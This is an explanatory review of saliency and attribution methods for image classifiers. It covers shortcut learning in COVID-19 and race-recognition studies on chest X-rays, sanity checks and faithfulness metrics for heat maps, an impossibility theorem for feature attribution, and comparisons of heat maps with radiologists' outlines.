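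The heat maps were computed with expected gradients, using COVID-negative training images as baselines. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Many also highlighted the laterality markers (letters showing which side of the body is which), the edges of the image, or the outline of the heart or the diaphragm. One positive X-ray was highlighted most strongly in the bottom corners, and another only at the diaphragm. Drawing the baselines from the other dataset produced similar maps.

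DeGrave and colleagues say path-based methods are proven to give importance to important pixels. This claim is too strong. For the function min(x1, x2), integrated gradients can give no importance to an input even though removing it would reduce the output to zero. However, DeGrave and colleagues did not rely on heat maps alone.

They also trained a pair of generative networks on each dataset, one to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the other to do the reverse. Two further networks, trained alongside them to distinguish generated images from real ones, pushed the generators towards realistic results. Training also required cycle consistency, meaning that converting an image and then converting it back should recover the original. This made the generators less likely to produce an image of a completely different patient.

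The translated images had cloudier or clearer lungs, and cloudiness is a real sign of COVID-19. The generators also often added or removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the translated images to the opposite class. This shows that the changes together were enough to reverse the decision, but not how much each one mattered. The generators had learned the differences between the two groups of images, and a classifier does not have to use all of them.

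### Swapping a marker by hand

To test a single cue, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, changing nothing else. They measured the classifier's output in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37 for the positive image and rose from −13.86 to −0.01 for the negative one.

The changes look different as probabilities. For the positive image, the network's probability of COVID-19 fell from about 99.995% to 98.7%, so it would still have diagnosed the disease. For the negative image, the probability rose from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%, although nothing in the patient's body had changed.

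Pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a network, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They calculated a p-value as (r + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of random swaps and r is the number that had a larger effect than the marker. For the positive image, no random swap lowered the output more than the marker did, giving a p-value of 1/1,001, or 0.000999. For the negative image, four random swaps had a larger effect, giving a p-value of 0.005. The marker therefore mattered far more than its size would suggest, at least in this pair of images.

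The heat maps had also marked the shoulders, which tended to be at the very top of positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. Moving the shoulders and collarbones of a negative X-ray to the top corners raised the log odds from −11.24 to −4.77. Here too, only about four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. The probability was still below 1%, so this cue alone was not enough for a diagnosis.

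### Why another hospital may not reveal the fault

Testing at an outside hospital catches a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. Suppose staff at both hospitals X-ray the sickest patients in bed and the others standing up. A network that recognises how the patient was positioned will do well at both, even if it has learned nothing about the disease.

To check whether this was a realistic concern, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. These networks reached AUCs of about 0.95 or higher at both the original and the outside hospitals. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore use sex as a cue and still pass the outside test if, for example, men made up more of the positive cases everywhere. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that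 only a minority of their COVID-19 classifiers' performance came from real signs of the disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the rest depended on these cues.

DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, according to the Allen School, the University of Washington computer science school where the researchers worked. Several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. According to Physics World, the researchers advised that every hospital contributing to a dataset should supply both positive and negative images.

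Other shortcuts in COVID-19 data had no specific location, so heat maps could hardly have revealed them. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* described classifiers that each responded to one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a "detective" can separate positive from negative images in a dataset, the property is available as a shortcut. This test revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

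### Race in every part of the image

Radiologists generally assume that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks can. They trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). The AUCs were 0.97 to 0.99 on held-out images from the same collection and 0.91 to 0.98 on the other collections. Networks could also distinguish Black from White patients in chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck.

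Nobody had deliberately trained a diagnostic network to recognise race. The worry was that such a network might learn to do so anyway and then use race as a shortcut, without any doctor being able to notice.

Gichoya and colleagues first tested whether known differences between the groups explained the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, disease labels with 0.61 at most, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build with 0.65. Black patients have higher bone density on average, but clipping the brightest pixels, where bone appears, still left AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94 for Black patients. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, so disease differences may explain part of the result, although balancing the data may also have left fewer images to learn from.

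They then looked for the signal in the images:

- **Cropping.** They divided the X-rays into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases one square alone was almost as good as the whole image. The area outside the lungs gave better predictions than the lungs, but neither matched the full image.
- **Resolution.** AUCs stayed above 0.95 for images of 160 by 160 pixels or more. They fell at lower resolutions, but even at 4 by 4 pixels the result was better than guessing.
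- **Blur and noise.** AUCs fell to between 0.64 and 0.72 on blurred images and to between 0.74 and 0.80 on noisy ones.
- **Frequency.** A filter can keep only the coarse patterns in an image or only the fine ones. With coarse patterns alone, performance dropped sharply only when the image was already badly degraded. With fine patterns alone, it stayed high even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray.

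The heat maps did not locate the signal. Covering the areas they marked lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or higher. Gichoya and colleagues call the maps "non-contributory" because no region consistently informed the decisions.

Even a faithful heat map might fail in this way. If any one of the nine squares is enough to produce the label, removing them one at a time gives each square zero credit, as in the earlier example of two inputs that were each enough. Shapley values give each square one ninth of the credit. Both maps would be evenly coloured and correct by their own definitions, but neither would help a person work out what the signal was.

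It is less clear that any one network used the whole image. Gichoya and colleagues trained new networks on the filtered images for the frequency tests, and trained others on single squares of the image. These experiments measure what information the images contain, but a network trained on complete X-rays may have used only some of it.

### Later searches for the signal

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the signal lay in the grey levels of the pixels rather than in anatomy. They used counts of the pixels at each brightness, which discard every shape in the image. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that these counts were enough to identify race. Cropping would not remove such a signal, and a heat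 map would have no location to mark. But brightness depends on the machine and its settings as well as on the body.

Sutariya and Petersen cite a 2024 study by W. Lotter, which found that technical settings, including the view, contribute strongly to classifiers' recognition of race. In a PA (posterior-anterior) view, the beam enters through the back, usually with the patient standing. In an AP (anterior-posterior) view, it enters through the front, often because the patient is in bed.

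Google researchers found the same cue with a different method, StylEx, which Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) describe in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. StylEx trains an image generator to reproduce a picture so that the classifier gives the copy the same score as the original. It then alters one visual attribute at a time, producing counterfactual images, and keeps the attributes that change the score most. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and other experts decides what these attributes might mean.

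The researchers first tried StylEx on tasks with a known answer. For cataracts it found the spoke-like opacities that doctors look for, and for abnormal chest X-rays it found an enlarged left side of the heart. It also found that thicker eyeliner went with lower predicted haemoglobin. Women wear more make-up and tend to have less haemoglobin than men, so the classifier was probably using eyeliner as a shortcut.

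One attribute for race was the position of the collarbones, which appear at different heights in PA and AP views. The researchers confirmed that the racial mix of patients in their data differed between the two views in the direction the attribute suggested. DeGrave and colleagues had moved the collarbones in images by hand and seen the predicted odds of COVID-19 rise, so this sign of how a patient was positioned may have affected predictions of both race and COVID-19.

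Lang and Cole-Lewis do not claim that the view causes the prediction. But their finding weakens one of Gichoya and colleagues' arguments. Gichoya and colleagues had noted that in two of their collections, all patients at a given hospital went through the same imaging process, presumably regardless of race. If patients of some races are more likely than others to be X-rayed in bed, the process depends on race even within one hospital.

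*RadDiff* (2026) also attributes the networks' success largely to factors other than biology. Its method describes in words the differences between two sets of X-rays. The researchers trained a vision transformer on 15,000 X-rays and compared images from patients it had classified as White or Asian with more than 95% confidence. Because they chose the clearest cases, the differences they found may be less important for other patients.

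Konate, Lebrat and colleagues (2025) returned to heat maps in *Interpretability of AI race detection model in medical imaging with saliency methods*, testing eight methods on chest X-rays. They checked whether the network could predict race from the marked region alone, and whether removing that region made its predictions wrong. When the region covered 30% of the image, only RISE passed both tests. This method repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records which visible parts go with a high score. The result suggests that the network's evidence was less evenly spread than Gichoya and colleagues' experiments implied. But a region covering almost a third of an X-ray is a vague location, and it does not show what property the network used there. Konate and colleagues also advise caution, partly because the network may sometimes rely on low-level image features.

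### Whether diagnostic networks use it

A network that can recognise race when trained to do so may not use race when trained to detect disease. Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to detect disease, then replaced the final layer with one trained to predict race, keeping the other layers frozen. The AUC was 0.64 on images from the original hospital and 0.62 on images from another, far below the roughly 0.97 of networks trained to predict race from the start. They also cite Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in diagnostic networks as in a network trained only on everyday photographs, which suggests that diagnostic training had added little of it.

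Cropping the X-rays to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for recognizing race at the other hospital from 0.623 to 0.593 and hardly affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the race AUC further, to 0.566, but also lowered the diagnostic AUC from 0.742 to 0.696. Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, though it did not affect race recognition on images from the original hospital.

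*Drop the shortcuts* (2024) concludes that networks can exploit demographic features as shortcuts, and that altering the images during training and testing helps to hide these features. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found that a leading chest X-ray model missed disease more often in some groups, including Black and female patients, and that these gaps were larger than those of radiologists. Even if a model can recognise race and performs worse for some groups, this does not prove that one causes the other. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) takes a more direct approach, which its researchers had earlier used on brain scans, and compares the heat map for a disease with the heat map for race or sex. Similar maps may indicate a shortcut, but the two tasks may also depend on the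 same part of the body for different reasons.

Measuring performance by AUC can hide a difference between groups. Suppose that in one group two healthy patients score 0.2 and 0.4 and two sick patients score 0.6 and 0.8, and that in another group every score is 0.15 higher. The AUC is 1 in both groups, because the sick patients always score above the healthy ones. But if the classifier reports disease at any score above 0.5, it gives a false alarm for one of the two healthy patients in the second group and none in the first.

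*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models. On images from one hospital, none of the models had a statistically significant difference between racial groups in AUC or in the share of sick patients detected. The rate of false alarms differed significantly in 107 models at that hospital and in 54 on images from a second hospital. The AUC test may have missed smaller differences, because at the first hospital a difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant.

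## Do heat maps depend on the network? Random weights and competing measures

A heat map that explains a network's decision should change if the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and computing the heat maps again. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot show what the trained network had learned. Two popular methods produced maps that hardly changed. (Adebayo's experiments with hospital tags on X-rays came four years later.)

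### From a gradient to a picture

The simplest method the researchers tested was the plain gradient of the logit with respect to each pixel, which Simonyan and colleagues had also used. A variant, gradient times input, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. For the unit f = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) with both inputs at 1, both gradients are 1, so gradient times input assigns 1 to each input, as LRP did. Gradient times input and LRP are equivalent in ReLU networks without biases.

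Guided backpropagation changes the backward calculation by setting negative gradients to zero at each ReLU. Its maps usually look much cleaner than plain gradient maps, but they can get the sign of a pixel's effect wrong. Suppose that a pixel x feeds two hidden units, h1 and h2, both equal to ReLU(x), and that the logit is 2·h1 − 3·h2. For positive x the true gradient is 2 − 3 = −1, so brightening the pixel lowers the score. Guided backpropagation drops the −3 and gives 2, which wrongly implies that brightening the pixel raises the score.

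Grad-CAM works with the activation maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. For each activation map A^k, the program averages the gradient of the logit S over the map's Z positions:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij.

It then multiplies each activation map by its average, adds up the results, and sets negative totals to zero:

heat map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).

In a small example, two activation maps have four positions each. The gradients for map 1 are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.5. The gradients for map 2 are all −1.

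| Position | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 · map 1 − 1 · map 2 | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the top left remains, because map 2 cancelled map 1's activity at the bottom left. The program then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. In ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, the last grid has only 7 by 7 positions, so Grad-CAM maps are blurry. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map.

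### Random weights and shuffled labels

The largest network in the test was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with a thousand labels. Adebayo and colleagues randomised its weights in 17 stages, from the layer that produces the logits down to the first layer, and computed new maps at every stage. They also randomised one layer at a time while the others kept their trained weights, and got similar results.

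"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared heat maps from a trained network with maps made after its weights were randomized. It used several measures, including the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the weights did. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

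Integrated gradients and gradient times input still produced a recognisable bird after several stages when applied to a photograph of a junco, but the signs had changed, so pixels that had counted for the label now often counted against it. The rank correlation fell to zero almost at once when the researchers kept the signs, but the maps remained similar when they used absolute values. Someone who looks only at how strongly each pixel is coloured could therefore see much the same bird for a trained network and a useless one.

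In another test, they trained networks on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing with shuffled labels, until the networks got more than 95% of those labels right. Such a network can only have memorised its training images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed. Guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label. Integrated gradients maps kept the digit's shape too, so an analyst could have taken any of these for a sensible explanation.

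### Why an edge detector can look like an explanation

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture. It uses no network and no training, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some heat maps. People expect the evidence for an object's label to lie along its outline, so a map of edges looks plausible.

They traced part of the resemblance to convolution itself, using a network with one kernel, a ReLU and a final sum. A single row of pixels can show the effect. In this example, the brightnesses are 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, the row continues in the same way on both sides, and the kernel has the random weights −1, 0.5 and 0.7. At each position, the network adds −1 times the left neighbour, 0.5 times the pixel and 0.7 times the right neighbour.

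Away from the edge, these sums are positive and pass through the ReLU, so every pixel has the gradient −1 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2. At the last 5 and the first 1, the sums are −1.8 and −3.8, and the ReLU blocks them. Pixels nearby lose part of their gradient, and the gradients along the row become

0.2, 0.2, 1.2, 0.7, −1, −0.5, 0.2, 0.2.

The four pixels around the edge stand out even though the kernel is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers.

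In pictures of white digits on black, the background pixels are zero, so gradient times input is zero everywhere outside the digit. The same is true of integrated gradients with a black baseline. Both methods will therefore show the outline of the digit for any network, trained or random.

### Objections to the test

If a picture contains only a digit, a correct map for the trained network marks the digit. A map for a random network may mark it too, because there is nothing else to mark. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that such tasks confound the test, since the similarity between two maps may be due more to the pictures than to the method.

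They therefore designed tasks in which they knew what a correct map should mark. In one, every image was a pair of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the photograph from a particular group of five categories, here the espresso. A trained network was about 77% accurate. With random weights, guided backpropagation marked both photographs. With the trained network, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient marked only the espresso.

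Guided backpropagation passes this version of the test, although the evidence is example maps that readers must judge by eye. Nothing in training required the network to detect baboons, either, because no label depended on them. The experiment suggests that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned to detect. It does not test whether the map would change for a different label, which is the method's weak point.

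Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* with a conflict between two tests of heat maps. They covered the pixels that each method ranked highest with patches from a blurred copy of the image and recorded how fast the classifier's confidence fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but guided backpropagation and LRP did worse in the randomisation test. Binder had helped to develop LRP, but the objections that follow can be checked without using it.

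One objection concerns the structural similarity index (SSIM), which many versions of the test use to compare maps. It contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C).

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of maps A and B within a patch, C is a small constant, and σ_AB is their covariance, which is positive when the maps rise and fall together. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. For identical maps the covariance is also 1, and so is the factor. For unrelated maps the covariance is 0 and the factor is about 0.005. A program that ignored the network and produced random noise would therefore score almost perfectly on the randomisation test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the test gives gradient maps an unfair advantage.

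The other objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. The lower layers keep their trained weights, and if they do not respond to a pixel, the random layers above cannot respond to it either. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel zero before and after the randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised everything above the twelfth layer of VGG-16, another convolutional network, water and grass that had been irrelevant to the trained network stayed irrelevant. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. In one such network, randomising a single layer left many logits close to their old values, so a faithful map should not have changed much.

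This explains why some resemblance should remain, but it is a weaker defence of maps that still look the same when every layer is randomised, because no trained φ is left.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. They recommend randomising from the first layer upwards, or comparing the trained network only with a completely random one. To reduce the advantage of noisy methods, their first revised test averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. This narrowed the SSIM gap between the best and worst methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore explains only a small part of the differences between methods.

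Their second revised test does not compare two maps directly. It sorts a map's attributions into bins by value and computes the entropy,

ξ = −Σ p_i log(p_i),

where p_i is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low when most pixels have similar values and high when the values are spread evenly over the bins. The score is the relative increase in entropy after randomisation. If 90% of the pixels were in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy would be 0.33. If randomisation changed this to half and half, it would be 0.69, an increase of about 113%. Hedström and colleagues applied the test to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently the best. However, the bins do not record where the pixels are. A map that moved all its marks to another part of the image, with the same mix of values, would count as unchanged.

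The choice of similarity measure can determine whether a heat map appears to depend on the network's weights. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a small vision transformer for medical images that produces its own heat map. After the researchers randomised all its weights, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, where 1 means the maps are proportional. Yet the overlap between the most important 10% of each map was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.2, 1.1) and (1.2, 1.0, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though they rank their first two entries in opposite orders.

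A map's appearance can wrongly suggest that it depends on the network, or that it doesn't. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) resemble the output of an edge detector, but after full randomisation the marked regions shared only about 4% of their combined area with the original ones. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), by contrast, randomising the last three layers of VGG-16 left the pixel order from a new variant of LRP practically unchanged, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Some similarity is expected under Binder and colleagues' argument, but a nearly identical map cannot explain why the network chose one label over another, because the network makes that choice in those three layers.

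### Scoring a map by removing pixels

The randomisation test can reveal a bad method, but passing it does not show that a map marks the right pixels. Researchers usually test this by changing the image. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the label's probability at each step. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities, which is roughly their average and is different from the AUC that measures how well a classifier ranks cases. If one map gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, the average is 0.27, while another that gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 averages 0.52. The first map scores better because removing its top pixels lowers the probability sooner.

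The insertion score reverses the procedure. The program starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels with the highest attributions first, so a high average is good. To compute a third measure, faithfulness correlation, the program perturbs many random sets of pixels and correlates the sum of each set's attributions with the resulting drop in the output. The correlation is high when large sums go with large drops.

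All three depend on what replaces a missing pixel. Common choices are black, grey, the average colour of the dataset and a blurred copy, and none of them only removes information. A photograph of a dog with a grey hole where its head was is unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in the probability of "dog" does not prove that the network used the head as evidence. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) notes that deletion can give a good score for the shape of the removed region instead of its content.

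A procedure called ROAR retrains the network on images with pixels removed, so that such images resemble its training data. But retraining produces a different network, so ROAR doesn't directly test the original one.

A method can also optimise the score directly. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a program to produce maps that score well on deletion and insertion. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) adjusted each map to make its insertion score as high as possible. The resulting maps had the best insertion scores of all the methods they compared, but they were fragmented and noisy. The procedure could even get the network to output the chosen label from a completely black image, presumably because the pattern of retained and replaced pixels itself acted as a picture.

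To test whether the network was still using its original evidence, the researchers looked for the channels (activation maps) that supported its prediction for the unaltered image. They switched off channels in a late layer one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered the label's probability most, until the probability had halved. Then they repeated the insertion test with those channels off. For the optimised maps, 79% to 82% of the insertion score remained on convolutional networks, so the restored pixels had produced the right label largely without the features that originally supported it. A high insertion score can therefore be accurate about the network's output but misleading about how the network reached its decision.

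Someone can also manipulate a heat map deliberately, because changes to an image that are too small to see can alter the map greatly without changing the classifier's label.

### Fifteen methods on nine measures

Kavak and Wachinger's *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (November 2026) compares fifteen methods on nine measures, using three collections of photographs (ImageNet, pets and flowers) and two networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. It mainly tests whether integrated gradients improves when an image generator supplies the path from the baseline to the image. It did not improve consistently, and straight paths from random noise, which need no generator, did as well or better.

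Besides deletion, insertion and faithfulness correlation, the measures included the pointing game, which is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Another used SSIM to compare the map for the correct label with the map for another label chosen at random. A value near 1 means the map hardly depends on the label. The table gives averages for some of the methods.

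| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | Pointing game (high is good) | Similarity between labels (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation* | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Guided Grad-CAM* | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Gradient, with signs | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
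| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

*ResNet-50 only, so these rows are not strictly comparable with the others.

Guided backpropagation found the object in 84% of the images, but it drew almost the same map for any label, and its attributions had almost no correlation with changes in the output. These findings fit both the 2018 result and Yona and Greenfeld's if the method responds to whatever a network detects in an image, regardless of the label being explained. They also show that scoring maps by whether they mark the object can be misleading. The horse classifier relied on a copyright tag, so a faithful map of its decision would mark the tag and score lower.

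The two gradient rows come from the same calculation and differ only in whether the program kept the signs. Keeping the signs gave the better deletion score, and dropping them gave the better insertion score. A researcher who reported only one of these measures could have recommended either version, depending on which measure they chose.

Kavak and Wachinger's version of integrated gradients, which uses 16 noise baselines, ranked first on seven of the nine measures. Its lead is clear, but its faithfulness correlation is only 0.21. The similarity between labels relies on SSIM, and Binder and colleagues showed that noise alone can make SSIM low. A similarity of 0.98 is therefore stronger evidence of a fault than 0.40 is of a good explanation.

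### When measures put explanations in opposite orders

Different explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5, according to Sarpong and Commey. If measures of explanation quality agreed with each other, researchers could at least use them to decide which explanation was better.

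Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that they cannot always do so. Their example from November 2026 has four inputs and an output of 20. Removing inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They scored three explanations in three ways:

- **Infidelity** is the average squared difference between each attribution and the drop when that input is removed. Low is good.
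- **Sufficiency** is the drop in the output when only the two inputs with the highest attributions remain. Low is good.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the drop when those two inputs are removed. High is good.

| Attributions | Top two inputs | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

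Each explanation is best in one column, as marked in bold. The explanation that exactly predicts the effect of removing any one input is the worst by both other measures. The output is 1 when only inputs 1 and 2 are kept, and 6 when only inputs 3 and 4 are kept. As in the two-input ReLU unit, this happens because an input's contribution depends on which others are present.

All of these numbers are measured correctly. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete without specifying what it is supposed to show. A heat map might be meant to show that the marked pixels are enough for the label, that the label would be lost without them, or how small changes to the pixels would affect the output. They recommend choosing the measure that matches the explanation's use, and give the example of the reasons US lenders must provide for refusing credit.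 Comprehensiveness would suit a radiologist who wants to know whether a marked shadow was necessary for a diagnosis better than sufficiency would. But the altered images remain unfamiliar to the network even when the measure is well chosen. Their framework also leaves out tests that change the network itself, so it can't be used to decide how much weight to give the randomisation test.

### An impossibility theorem

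Users often want to know how a decision would respond to a change. Would the predicted probability of disease fall if a watermark on an X-ray were fainter? Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods cannot guarantee an answer. The theorem has four assumptions:

1. The method is complete, so the attributions add up to the output minus the (average) output at the baseline.
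2. The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
3. The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
4. The class of possible models is rich enough. Whatever a model does within that range, the class must include models that do the same there and continue in straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

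Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. Suppose a user applies some rule, which may include chance, to their attributions to decide whether the output rises or falls as one input increases. Let p be the probability that the rule correctly answers "rises" for the rising model that is hardest for it, and let q be the corresponding probability for falling models. The theorem states that p + q cannot exceed 1 for any such rule. A user can reach 1 without looking at the attributions, either by tossing a coin (p = q = 0.5) or by always answering "rises" (p = 1, q = 0).

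A model with one input shows why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and suppose that f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Completeness fixes the attribution at 1 − 0 = 1. The curve may be rising, falling or flat at x = 1 without changing the attribution, which depends only on the two endpoints. Conversely, two models can be identical near x = 1 and get different attributions because they differ at the baseline. For many inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues use models that depend on only one of them. Linearity then gives the other inputs zero attribution, and completeness fixes the attribution of the remaining input.

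A positive attribution therefore does not guarantee that increasing the input raises the output, and an attribution of zero does not guarantee that the model ignores the input. The theorem concerns what a user can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey misstate it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity.

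It is also a worst-case result, because a rule has to work for every model in the class, including models that no training procedure would produce. Attributions might still be informative about ordinary networks. To investigate this, Bilodeau and colleagues first considered functions of the form ax^n − x with a random coefficient a. Under certain conditions on the baseline, the attribution had the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time, which is better than guessing but poor for such simple functions.

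They then trained ten convolutional networks on each of three image collections: digits, clothing and small colour photographs. For 20 images from each, they changed single pixels and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted it with close to chance accuracy, as did the plain gradient and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem extends to groups of inputs, but the experiments tested only single pixels, which usually have little influence. The results therefore do not show that a heat map is equally uninformative about a whole marker or a shadow in a lung.

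Several possibilities remain open. If a model is linear, most methods describe it correctly. For a sufficiently small change, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to an input. For larger changes, the user can alter the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how often this would reveal that a model depends on an input it should ignore. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, and the user tries n random changes of up to δ, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε is at least

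1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each trial has a 40% chance of success, so five trials detect the effect 92% of the time. The test produces no false alarms because it reports an effect only when a trial shows one.

The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a watermark of ten pixels, the same calculation needs roughly 20,000 runs to reach a detection rate above 90%. Someone who already suspects a particular cue needs far fewer. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, tested the laterality marker on an X-ray with one swap, plus 1,000 random swaps for comparison.

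## Heat maps in front of doctors: do they mark the disease, and do they help?

A doctor who sees a heat map beside an X-ray can check whether it marks the signs of disease. The comparison helps only if the map marks the disease when the classifier has recognised it, and if doctors distrust the classifier when the map marks something else. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly on chest X-rays.

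### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven kinds of heat map with radiologists' outlines in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. The test images were 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients in CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, including enlarged hearts, lung lesions, fluid around the lungs, and devices such as pacemakers and tubes. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree.

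The researchers tested Grad-CAM (which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer), its relatives Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion. They tried three of these methods on three convolutional architectures and the other four on one. Grad-CAM on the DenseNet-121 network generally matched the outlines most closely, so they used that combination for the detailed comparison with the radiologists.

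They used two scores, overlap and hit rate. Overlap, or intersection over union, is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. For example, a radiologist's outline might cover 100 small squares and a heat map 50, of which 30 lie inside the outline. Together they cover 120 squares, so the overlap is 30/120 = 0.25. The hit rate, the same measure as the pointing game, is more lenient because only the map's highest point has to lie inside the outline.

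A map can do poorly on one score and well on the other. In one X-ray with fluid around a lung, the overlap was only 0.078, but the highest point of the map lay inside the outline, so it counted as a hit.

On average, Grad-CAM's overlap was about a quarter lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower. Its overlap was significantly worse for five of the ten findings, and its hit rate was significantly worse for seven. For two findings, collapsed lung tissue and lung tissue filled with fluid, its overlap was better than the radiologists'. Even the radiologists' best average overlap with the reference outlines, for enlarged hearts, was only 0.72.

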